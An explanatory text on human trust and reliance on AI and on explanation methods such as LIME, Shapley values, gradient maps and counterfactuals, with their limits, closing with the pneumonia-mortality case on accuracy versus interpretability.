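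In the usual terms, which come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), misuse means relying on automation too heavily and disuse means using it too little. A pilot who stops checking the instruments because the autopilot has always held its course is misusing it. Switching off an alarm after several false alarms is disuse, and the operator may then miss a real emergency. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) noted in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that people often made both mistakes, and that a dramatic increase in automation had not brought a matching improvement in performance.

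*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how trust affects people's use of automation. People tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, and they fall back on trust when a system is too complicated to understand fully. If so, designers should aim for calibration, a match between users' trust and the system's actual capabilities, because more trust is not necessarily better.

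Reasoning about a system's performance is only one source of trust. *Trust in automation* also lists analogical and affective processes, so people may trust a new system because they trust similar ones, or because of how it makes them feel. A professional-looking explanation could raise trust in this way without giving the user anything to reason about.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, its ability to do what the user expects of it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing users, and engineers can test trustworthiness without involving users.

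Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. A nurse may distrust a program and follow it anyway because the hospital requires it. Another may trust the program but check every output because a mistake would be serious.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust in an AI system always concerns a particular contract, an explicit or implicit agreement about what the system will do and in what circumstances. A doctor could reasonably trust one of the pneumonia networks for patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data but not for patients from elsewhere, so whether the doctor trusts the model depends on which patients it is used for.

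Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a program because it has an excellent interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the interface may be a fair sign of quality. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user would trust the program as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted. Researchers can test this by measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of it was warranted.

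*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If a user trusts a program because of its excellent interface, and the program also happens to be very accurate, the user trusts it to the right degree for the wrong reason. This does no harm until an update makes the model worse. Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted, and *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) makes avoiding unwarranted distrust part of the goal. Jacovi and colleagues add that warranted distrust lets people use an imperfect system at all, because they know when to disregard it.

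One objection to the word "trust" is that people can rely on a model but cannot trust it. The philosopher Annette Baier used "reliance" for inanimate objects, such as a stool that someone expects to hold their weight. If the stool breaks, the person may be hurt but has no grounds for feeling betrayed, because a stool has no intentions. On this view, talk of trust may lead people to expect goodwill from a machine.

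Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems. This defence is weak because, on their own view, AI has no real intentions and so these people are mistaken. A better reply is that explainable AI does not need the word. It aims to have people act on right outputs and not on wrong ones, which is entirely a matter of reliance. Users may still trust the developers in Baier's sense, since developers do have intentions. Users' attitude towards the system, whatever it is called, is also still worth studying because it influences what they do and can change quickly.

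### How a visible error changes trust

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's later performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

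Before the main task, one group made 15 predictions and learned how far off their predictions were. A second group saw the model's predictions and the true results for 15 applicants, a third made their own predictions and also saw the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, earning one dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. *An example data analysis* reanalyzes the data from this experiment and reports how many people chose the model.

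| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own errors | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's errors | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

The model was the better choice in every group. Its predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own, and its average error was about 22 percentiles, while theirs was about 27. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of the participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

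Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, but seeing human errors lowered confidence in the human predictions in only one of them.

Some of the lost confidence was reasonable, however. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results estimated that the model would come within five percentiles 47 per cent of the time. Judging by the payments, the true figure was about 18 per cent. Those who had seen only the model's errors came much closer, estimating 28 per cent. They overestimated themselves by more, putting their own success rate at 33 per cent when participants actually managed about 14. Seeing the errors therefore made their beliefs about the model more accurate but their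 reliance on it less appropriate, because whether to rely on a model depends on how good the alternative is, and they had no feedback on their own forecasts.

Beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain whether people choose to rely on a model. Participants who saw both the model's errors and their own thought the model slightly more likely to come close to the right answer (37 per cent, against 32 per cent for themselves), but fewer than a quarter of them chose it. Across all five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

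The aversion also has limits. In the largest experiment, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Among those who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would, 55 per cent still bet on it after seeing it err, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not seen it err. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports later experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the error participants learned about shrank. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even within severe limits, and they performed better as a result.

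Dzindolet and colleagues studied students who used an automated aid to search photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. This result is awkward for explainable AI because knowing why a system errs in general can make its errors seem excusable without helping people spot them.

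### Why total accuracy is not enough

Suppose three people use a model that is right on 80 of 100 cases. Each case has one right answer and several wrong ones, so anyone who rejects a right output gets the case wrong, and anyone who rejects a wrong output may still choose another wrong answer.

| User | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Wrong outputs corrected | Final score |
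|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no explanations | 72 | 6 | 3 | 75 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Discriminates | 74 | 12 | 6 | 80 |

The discriminating user loses six right answers but gains six by correcting errors, so scores the same as the user who accepts everything. Only the discriminating user shows appropriate trust, but researchers cannot tell this from the final scores. Suppose researchers then give the first user explanations, and that user's score rises from 75 to 80. The explanations may have helped the user recognise errors, or they may have led the user to stop looking for them.

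The difference becomes visible if the model gets worse. Suppose it is right only half the time and users still accept, reject and correct its outputs at the same rates. A user who accepts everything now gets 50 answers out of 100 right. The discriminating user gets about 61 right, about 46 from accepting 92.5 per cent of the 50 right outputs and another 15 from correcting 30 per cent of the 50 wrong ones.

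In general, if the model is right with probability p, the user accepts a share a of its right outputs and corrects a share e of its wrong ones, the user's accuracy is

pa + (1 − p)e

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of p. The user's own judgement improves on this only if the errors corrected, (1 − p)e, outnumber the right answers rejected, p(1 − a). For the discriminating user the two are equal at p = 0.8, which is why the scores in the table match. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same user would score about 89, compared with 95 for accepting everything. The user without explanations breaks even at p = 0.6, and would do better to accept every output of a model more accurate than that.

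Constant rates are a simplification. People who know that a model is poor will probably accept fewer of its outputs, and the few errors of a very accurate model may be unusually hard to recognise. But the arithmetic shows why users find it harder to add anything as models improve. It also shows that a weak model can be useful to someone who knows where it fails. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. An explanation that reveals the pattern does not change the model's accuracy, but it lets the user judge which outputs to believe.

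### Measures of appropriate reliance

Three rates show differences between the users that the total does not. The user without explanations accepts 90 per cent of right outputs, the one who accepts everything 100 per cent, and the one who discriminates 92.5 per cent. They reject 30, 0 and 60 per cent of wrong outputs, respectively. Error recovery, the share of wrong outputs that the user replaces with the right answer, is 15, 0 and 30 per cent. Underreliance is the shortfall from 100 per cent in the acceptance rate, and overreliance is the shortfall in the rejection rate. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong output corrects it, so the rejection and recovery rates are the same. With more possible answers they can differ a lot, though a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one may still do some good by ordering another test.

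Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in their review of reliance measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that rates based only on final answers don't show whether the model made a difference, because a user who agrees with a right output may have reached the same answer independently. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that require people to answer both before and after seeing the model's output. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. The drawback is that people who must commit to an answer first probably think harder about the case than they would in ordinary work.

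Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the model's output was right. If a user has good reason to think the model is more likely to be right than they are, following it is sensible even when it errs, but the usual definition counts this as overreliance. The definition can also give contradictory diagnoses. In the worked example, the user without explanations scores five points less than the model alone, which suggests too little reliance. Yet this user accepted 14 wrong outputs and rejected only 8 right ones, which suggests too much reliance.

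Guo and colleagues define a user's reliance level as the probability that the user follows the model when its answer differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational person with the same information. A user can lose points by following the model too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss).

For example, suppose a user and a model disagree about 40 photographs, 20 sharp and 20 blurred. The model is right on 18 of the sharp ones and 6 of the blurred ones, and the user is right on the rest. The best policy is to follow the model only on the sharp photographs, which gives 32 right answers. A user who always follows the model gets 24 right, and the eight lost answers are reliance loss. A user who follows it on a random half of the photographs has the appropriate reliance level but gets only about 20 right,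 and the twelve lost answers are discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues suggest that people with mistaken beliefs about how often a model is right may only need to be told its accuracy on held-out data. People who know the accuracy but still choose badly between the model's answers and their own may need stronger incentives, prompts to think, or a better display of the information, possibly with explanations.

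Many studies don't measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for research published since 2018, found 729 results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Even in this group, the most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the AI was right. The review excluded studies that had only measures of this kind, so its counts probably overstate how often the field as a whole measures appropriate reliance.

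Researchers do not agree on what overreliance is. Raees and Papangelis define it in their text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only cases in which someone switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. The formula therefore excludes people who were wrong from the start and accepted a wrong output.

Twenty of the 22 studies also asked people for impressions such as their confidence or their trust in the system. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the participants have nothing to lose. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

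Nearly all of these measures also assume that an output is either right or wrong. Generative AI often produces text for which there is no single right answer, and a user may accept only part of it, for example by keeping two paragraphs of a drafted letter and rewriting the third. Raees and Papangelis found very little research on how to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI.

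## How is an explanation of a prediction produced?

Explanations can help people decide when to rely on a model only if they contain the right information, and what they contain depends on how a program computes them. Most post-hoc methods produce feature attributions, which score each part of the input, or feature, by its influence on the output. A feature may be a pixel, an image patch, a word or an entry on a loan application. Other methods look for a change to the input that would have changed the output.

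### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME works with any model because it only needs to submit inputs and read the outputs. Suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.95 that a photograph shows a wolf. LIME explains this output in four steps.

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
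2. It makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It fits a simple model that predicts these probabilities from the list of visible patches, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight.

The simple model is a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation. A patch has a large positive weight if the probability of "wolf" tended to be higher when the patch was visible. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

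Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the network, x the original photograph, z an altered copy and z′ the list of patches visible in that copy. The squared term is the gap between the network's output and the simple model's. The weight πₓ shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. The penalty Ω rules out any simple model with more than K non-zero weights, so that a person can read the result.

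The person who runs LIME chooses σ and K, and both can change the explanation. Suppose the network still gives its original prediction a probability of 95 per cent when any one patch is hidden, but makes a different prediction when three are hidden. With a small σ, only copies with hardly anything hidden count, so every patch appears unimportant. With a large σ, the same patches receive substantial weights. If the output depends on twenty patches and K is five, the explanation leaves out fifteen of them. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same photograph can also give different explanations.

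Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. A list of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is a property of the whole picture. And if the model is very irregular even close to the example, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

They also checked LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews, and limited each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations recovered over 90 per cent of the words these models used. Both kinds of model are simple, so the result is weaker evidence about deep networks.

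In another demonstration, an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its answer is wrong, because the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. This may be a fair judgment of the classifier as a whole, but the explanation could also lead a user to accept this particular wrong answer.

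### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Several researchers had used them to divide a prediction among its input features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then brought these methods, LIME and others into a common framework called SHAP.

Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time. Each addition changes the output by an amount that may depend on which features are already there. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders:

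φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a wolf detector uses only two features, snow and the animal's shape. It outputs 0.5 with neither, 0.9 with snow alone, 0.6 with shape alone and 0.95 with both. The features can be added in two orders.

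| Order | Change from snow | Change from shape |
|---|---|---|
| Snow first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05 |
| Shape first | 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.375 | 0.075 |

The two values add up to 0.45, the difference between 0.95 and 0.5. A user could infer that snow accounts for five times as much of this difference as the animal does. Since snow is a poor reason to call something a wolf, the user would be right to doubt the detector's answers on other snowy pictures. But the values do not show whether this answer is wrong, because the photograph may well be of a wolf in the snow.

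Shapley values also do not show what the detector would output without the snow. A second detector might output 0.5 with neither feature, 0.5 with the snow alone, 0.2 with the shape alone and 0.95 with both. Its Shapley values are the same as the first detector's, 0.375 for the snow and 0.075 for the shape, so a user who sees only these values can't tell the two detectors apart. Yet without the snow, the first detector outputs 0.6, which still favours "wolf", while the second outputs 0.2, which does not.

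Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from features, only Shapley values meet three reasonable requirements. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of the other features. LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee found a weighting of the altered copies that does.

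The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be missing. Most models cannot accept an input with gaps, so a program has to fill them, often with values from other examples. If it fills each gap independently, it can create a loan applicant who is 20 years old and has worked for 30 years. The explanation then partly reflects the model's behaviour on people who could not exist. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because 20 features have over a million subsets. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample.

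### Gradients and relevance maps

For images, many methods produce a map that is brighter where the pixels mattered more. The simplest, often called a saliency map, shows for each pixel how fast the score for "wolf" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient from Goodfellow's attack, computed for the score instead of the error.

A gradient only describes tiny changes. If the detector is already so sure of a wolf that a little more or less snow makes no difference, the gradient for the snow is close to zero, even if the snow produced the answer. A method called Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline, typically a black image, and fading in the photograph. It gives pixel j the attribution

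(xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average gradient for pixel j along the way from b to x

where xⱼ is the pixel's value in the photograph and bⱼ its value in the baseline. These attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, as Shapley values do. The baseline has side effects, however. With a black baseline, a black pixel has an attribution of exactly zero, so a wolf's black nose can never light up, however much the network relies on it.

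Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It divides the final score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels.

A bright region on any of these maps shows where the output was sensitive or where the method assigned credit, but not how the network used that region. If the animal's head is bright, the network may have used the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the outline against the background. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) add in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, so a map can look sensible just because it traces the object.

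A feature can also be important without being evidence for anything. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model corrects for it. For instance, it might compute

score = blood pressure − (100 + age/2)

Age has a clear weight in this formula, although knowing a patient's age alone would not help predict who has the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. In an image, the lighting could be a suppressor.

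*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows analytically that, in a problem with two features, most of the popular methods it examines give some importance to a suppressor. A doctor who sees age in the explanation may wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex might be discriminating, or it might be removing the influence of sex from another feature, and the attribution would not show which.

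It is debatable whether this is a fault in the methods. The model does use age, and a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know that. Reading the number as a fact about the disease is the mistake. Haufe and colleagues accept that a list of used features serves this purpose, but point out that doctors and regulators usually want to know something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly distinguishes an attribution from a causal effect. Most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen set of reference examples, and interpreting them as the effect of changing a feature requires assumptions that researchers rarely state.

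### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. A program finds such a change by searching for the input closest to the original that produces a different output.

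Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that let applicants understand a decision, contest it if it rests on an error, and learn what would get a better result next time. None of this requires knowing how the model works internally, so a bank can provide counterfactuals without publishing its model.

Counterfactuals can also distinguish the two wolf detectors. If a detector labels an image "wolf" whenever its output is above 0.5, removing the snow changes the second detector's label but not the first's. Changing the first detector's label requires removing both the snow and the animal.

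One decision usually has many counterfactuals. The same applicant might have got the loan with an income of £38,000 and less debt. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the program compares a pound of income with a year of employment, and that change may be useless if the applicant can't make it. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Doing so helps an honest user more, but it also lets a lender choose which reasons to disclose.

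The smallest change can also be meaningless to a person. The panda that a network classified as a gibbon after an invisible change fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the network identifies gibbons. And a change that alters the prediction may not affect the outcome being predicted. If a model detects a disease from its symptoms, treating a symptom may change the prediction without affecting the disease.

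A single counterfactual gives one point on the other side of the boundary but does not show how far the favourable region extends, so an applicant who reaches £46,000 but has slightly more debt may still be refused. Newer methods return lower and upper bounds for every feature. For example, an applicant might learn that the bank would lend to someone like them with an income between £45,000 and £60,000 and debts between £0 and £5,000. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this interval form with 236 people who estimated house prices, and it helped on some measures but not others.

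### Faithfulness in practice

LIME's weighted sum is a simple stand-in for the original model, and it generally cannot match a complicated model everywhere. A straight line can closely follow a curve near one point but moves away from it farther along. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe this as a dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. If a readable stand-in reproduced everything the original computes, people could use it as the model and would have no black box to explain. If it doesn't, it is unfaithful somewhere, and users may not know where.

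Methods such as LIME aim to be faithful only near the example they explain. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and comparing the model's response with what the explanation implies. Two common tests apply to explanations that name a few important features. The sufficiency test keeps only those features and measures how much the model's output falls, while the comprehensiveness test removes them and measures the same thing. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall only slightly in the first test and by a large amount in the second.

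These tests can give conflicting explanations. Suppose the first wolf detector also responds to a pale sky exactly as it does to snow. It outputs 0.9 for snow, sky or both without the animal's shape, 0.6 for the shape alone, and 0.95 for the shape with snow, sky or both. For a picture with all three, one explanation of the output is the snow and another is the shape.

| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature |
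|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The snow is the better explanation when judged by sufficiency, because the snow by itself keeps the output close to 0.95, but the shape is better when judged by comprehensiveness, because deleting the snow doesn't change the output while the sky is still there.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight such criteria. Some reward attributions that predict how much the output will change, others reward naming features whose removal changes it, and others reward naming features that are enough to preserve it. The paper argues that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims. For example, "The detector said wolf because of the snow" could mean that the snow was enough or that it was necessary, and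 here only the first is close to true.

### Why methods disagree

The detector with the pale sky also shows that two methods can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong. Deleting one feature at a time gives the shape a score of 0.05 and snow and sky zero, so the shape ranks first. Shapley values rank it last, with 0.07 for the shape and about 0.19 each for snow and sky. The methods disagree because the first measures the effect of removing one feature from the complete picture, while the second averages a feature's effect over every combination of the other features.

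Explaining a prediction is an underdetermined task, so different methods can solve different versions of it. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) trace most disagreement between explanations to this cause. Explanations can also differ when one method is run with different settings or when different programs implement the same formula.

In practice, explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Almost all usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Most were concerned when the top features, their ranking or the direction of their effect differed, but not when only the numbers did, since the methods use different scales.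 One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. If specialists have no good way to choose, users who see only one explanation are unlikely to realise that another method would have given a different one.

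Agreement between attribution methods is not strong evidence that their attributions are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual mathematical requirements tend to produce similar attributions, so two methods may agree because they share assumptions.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods are not a reliable way to answer basic questions about a model. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

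A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose it predicts the chance of repayment from income alone, and outputs 0.5 at a baseline of £20,000 and 0.7 for an applicant on £40,000. The attributions must add up to the difference of 0.2, and income is the only feature, so its attribution is 0.2. This is true whether the predicted chance is rising or falling with income at £40,000, so the applicant can't learn from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

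The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any attribution and any two ways a model's output might respond to a feature near the example, such as rising and falling, there are two models with exactly that attribution, one responding each way. Without further assumptions about the model, a user who relies on the attribution to tell which way it responds can't be sure of doing better than a random guess. This holds for models flexible enough to combine straight segments, as neural networks can.

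A positive attribution therefore does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does an attribution of zero show that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on estimated survival.

The researchers also ran experiments, because a theorem about every possible model might matter little for the models people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The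 image tests were hard because every feature was a single pixel, which rarely matters much on its own.

Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and rent nearly always rise together. If a model is trained twice, one copy may rely on income and the other, equally accurate, on rent. A faithful ranking would then differ between the copies, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about at least one copy or leave the two features unranked.

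### Explanations for a defined purpose

These results don't rule out useful approximations. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user with a precise question can often answer it by running the model. For instance, someone who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can change the watermark and see whether the output changes. In the paper's example, with ten features and a limit on how abruptly the model can respond, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90 per cent of such dependencies with no false alarms. Gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

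*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also treats explanations only as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. DeGrave and colleagues used their maps of COVID-19 X-rays this way, as a reason to try swapping the markers. Their maps only had to suggest a good experiment, but a doctor with one patient and one map usually has no time for an experiment and needs the map to be right.

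Whether the explanation is right depends on what the doctor wants to know. Haufe and colleagues complain that for many methods, the problem being solved is defined only by the method itself. For example, nobody has specified which features LIME ought to highlight, other than the ones it does highlight. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need, state it mathematically, and only then design a method. A minimal criterion is that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to what the model predicts, which would exclude suppressors. Researchers can test whether a method meets this criterion on artificial data with a known answer, such as brain scans to which they have added lesions.

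It is difficult to choose a criterion even for a narrow purpose, such as explaining a refusal of credit. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them by a form of Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method gives each of the first two problems 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons mentions only the late payments and the recent applications.

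Yet correcting either of the unmentioned problems would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the stated ones. If the record of heavy credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Judging each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would work here but fail in other cases. If an applicant has two problems and either one is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would be listed as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice narrows the choice of method but does not determine it.

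A correct explanation may also fail to help its reader. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), even fully correct attributions did not guarantee that people could predict an AI's decisions. But correctness is easier to secure if the model computes its output from the explanation, which *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) proposes as a criterion. The model produces a contribution for each readable feature and then combines them by a simple rule. No post-hoc method can add this property to a finished black box, so developers have to build it into the model from the start.

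## Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

A model built from parts that people can read is limited to what those parts can compute. In its 2016 announcement, DARPA assumed that this limit reduces accuracy, referring to an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability.

The assumption rested on recent experience. Learned models had displaced readable expert systems, and in 2012 a deep network had made a breakthrough on ImageNet. There is also a simple mathematical argument for it. If S is a set of readable models and F is a larger set that contains all of S, then

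min L(f) over F ≤ min L(f) over S

where L(f) is a model's error on the training data. A network that can imitate every short list of rules can always fit the training data at least as well as the best such list. But the gap may be tiny or zero, and the inequality holds only for the training data. On new cases a flexible model can do worse, because it may have fitted accidents in the examples it learned from.

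By the end of the programme in 2021, its managers had evidence that explainability can also improve performance. Training a system to produce explanations as well as answers gives it more guidance, which can lead it to a better representation of the problem. The managers did not expect this in every case. The evidence also doesn't settle whether interpretable models have to be less accurate, because a neural network that has learned to produce explanations is still not interpretable itself.

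### The pneumonia study

The best-known case comes from a 1990s project to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. Each model learned from 9,847 of the patients and predicted which of the others would die in hospital, using up to 46 findings from the start of their stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. About 11 per cent of the patients died.

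Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tested many versions of a program that learned if-then rules. The most accurate version was right about 89.9 per cent of the test patients, but it labelled almost everyone low-risk, and 422 of the patients it labelled low-risk died. The doctors needed a low-risk group in which at most about 1 per cent of patients died, rather than high ordinary accuracy. A version that met this limit put about a third of the patients in the group, and its ordinary accuracy was below 45 per cent.

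Cooper and colleagues had each model select the patients it rated most likely to survive, and counted how many of them died. When the models selected about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected died, whichever model was used. For selections of between 10 and 60 per cent, the eight models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that they would need at least 27,000 patients, and for some comparisons over two million, to establish that another model differed from logistic regression.

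The neural network's advantage looks larger when measured by AUC, the ranking measure also used for the X-ray networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, and scored 0.86 to logistic regression's 0.77 on a second dataset. The project still rejected the network as too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

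The reason was a rule that the rule-learning program had found: patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a doctor who followed the rule and sent asthmatic patients home would deprive them of the treatment that lowered their risk.

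Cooper and colleagues had data only on hospital patients, so they had to assume, as they stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. More records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Neither would a test on held-back patients, because they had received the same care, and a model scored better on the test if it had learned that asthma was protective.

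The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the neural network must have found it too. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without that feature, but they worried about patterns they did not know of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

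### Generalised additive models

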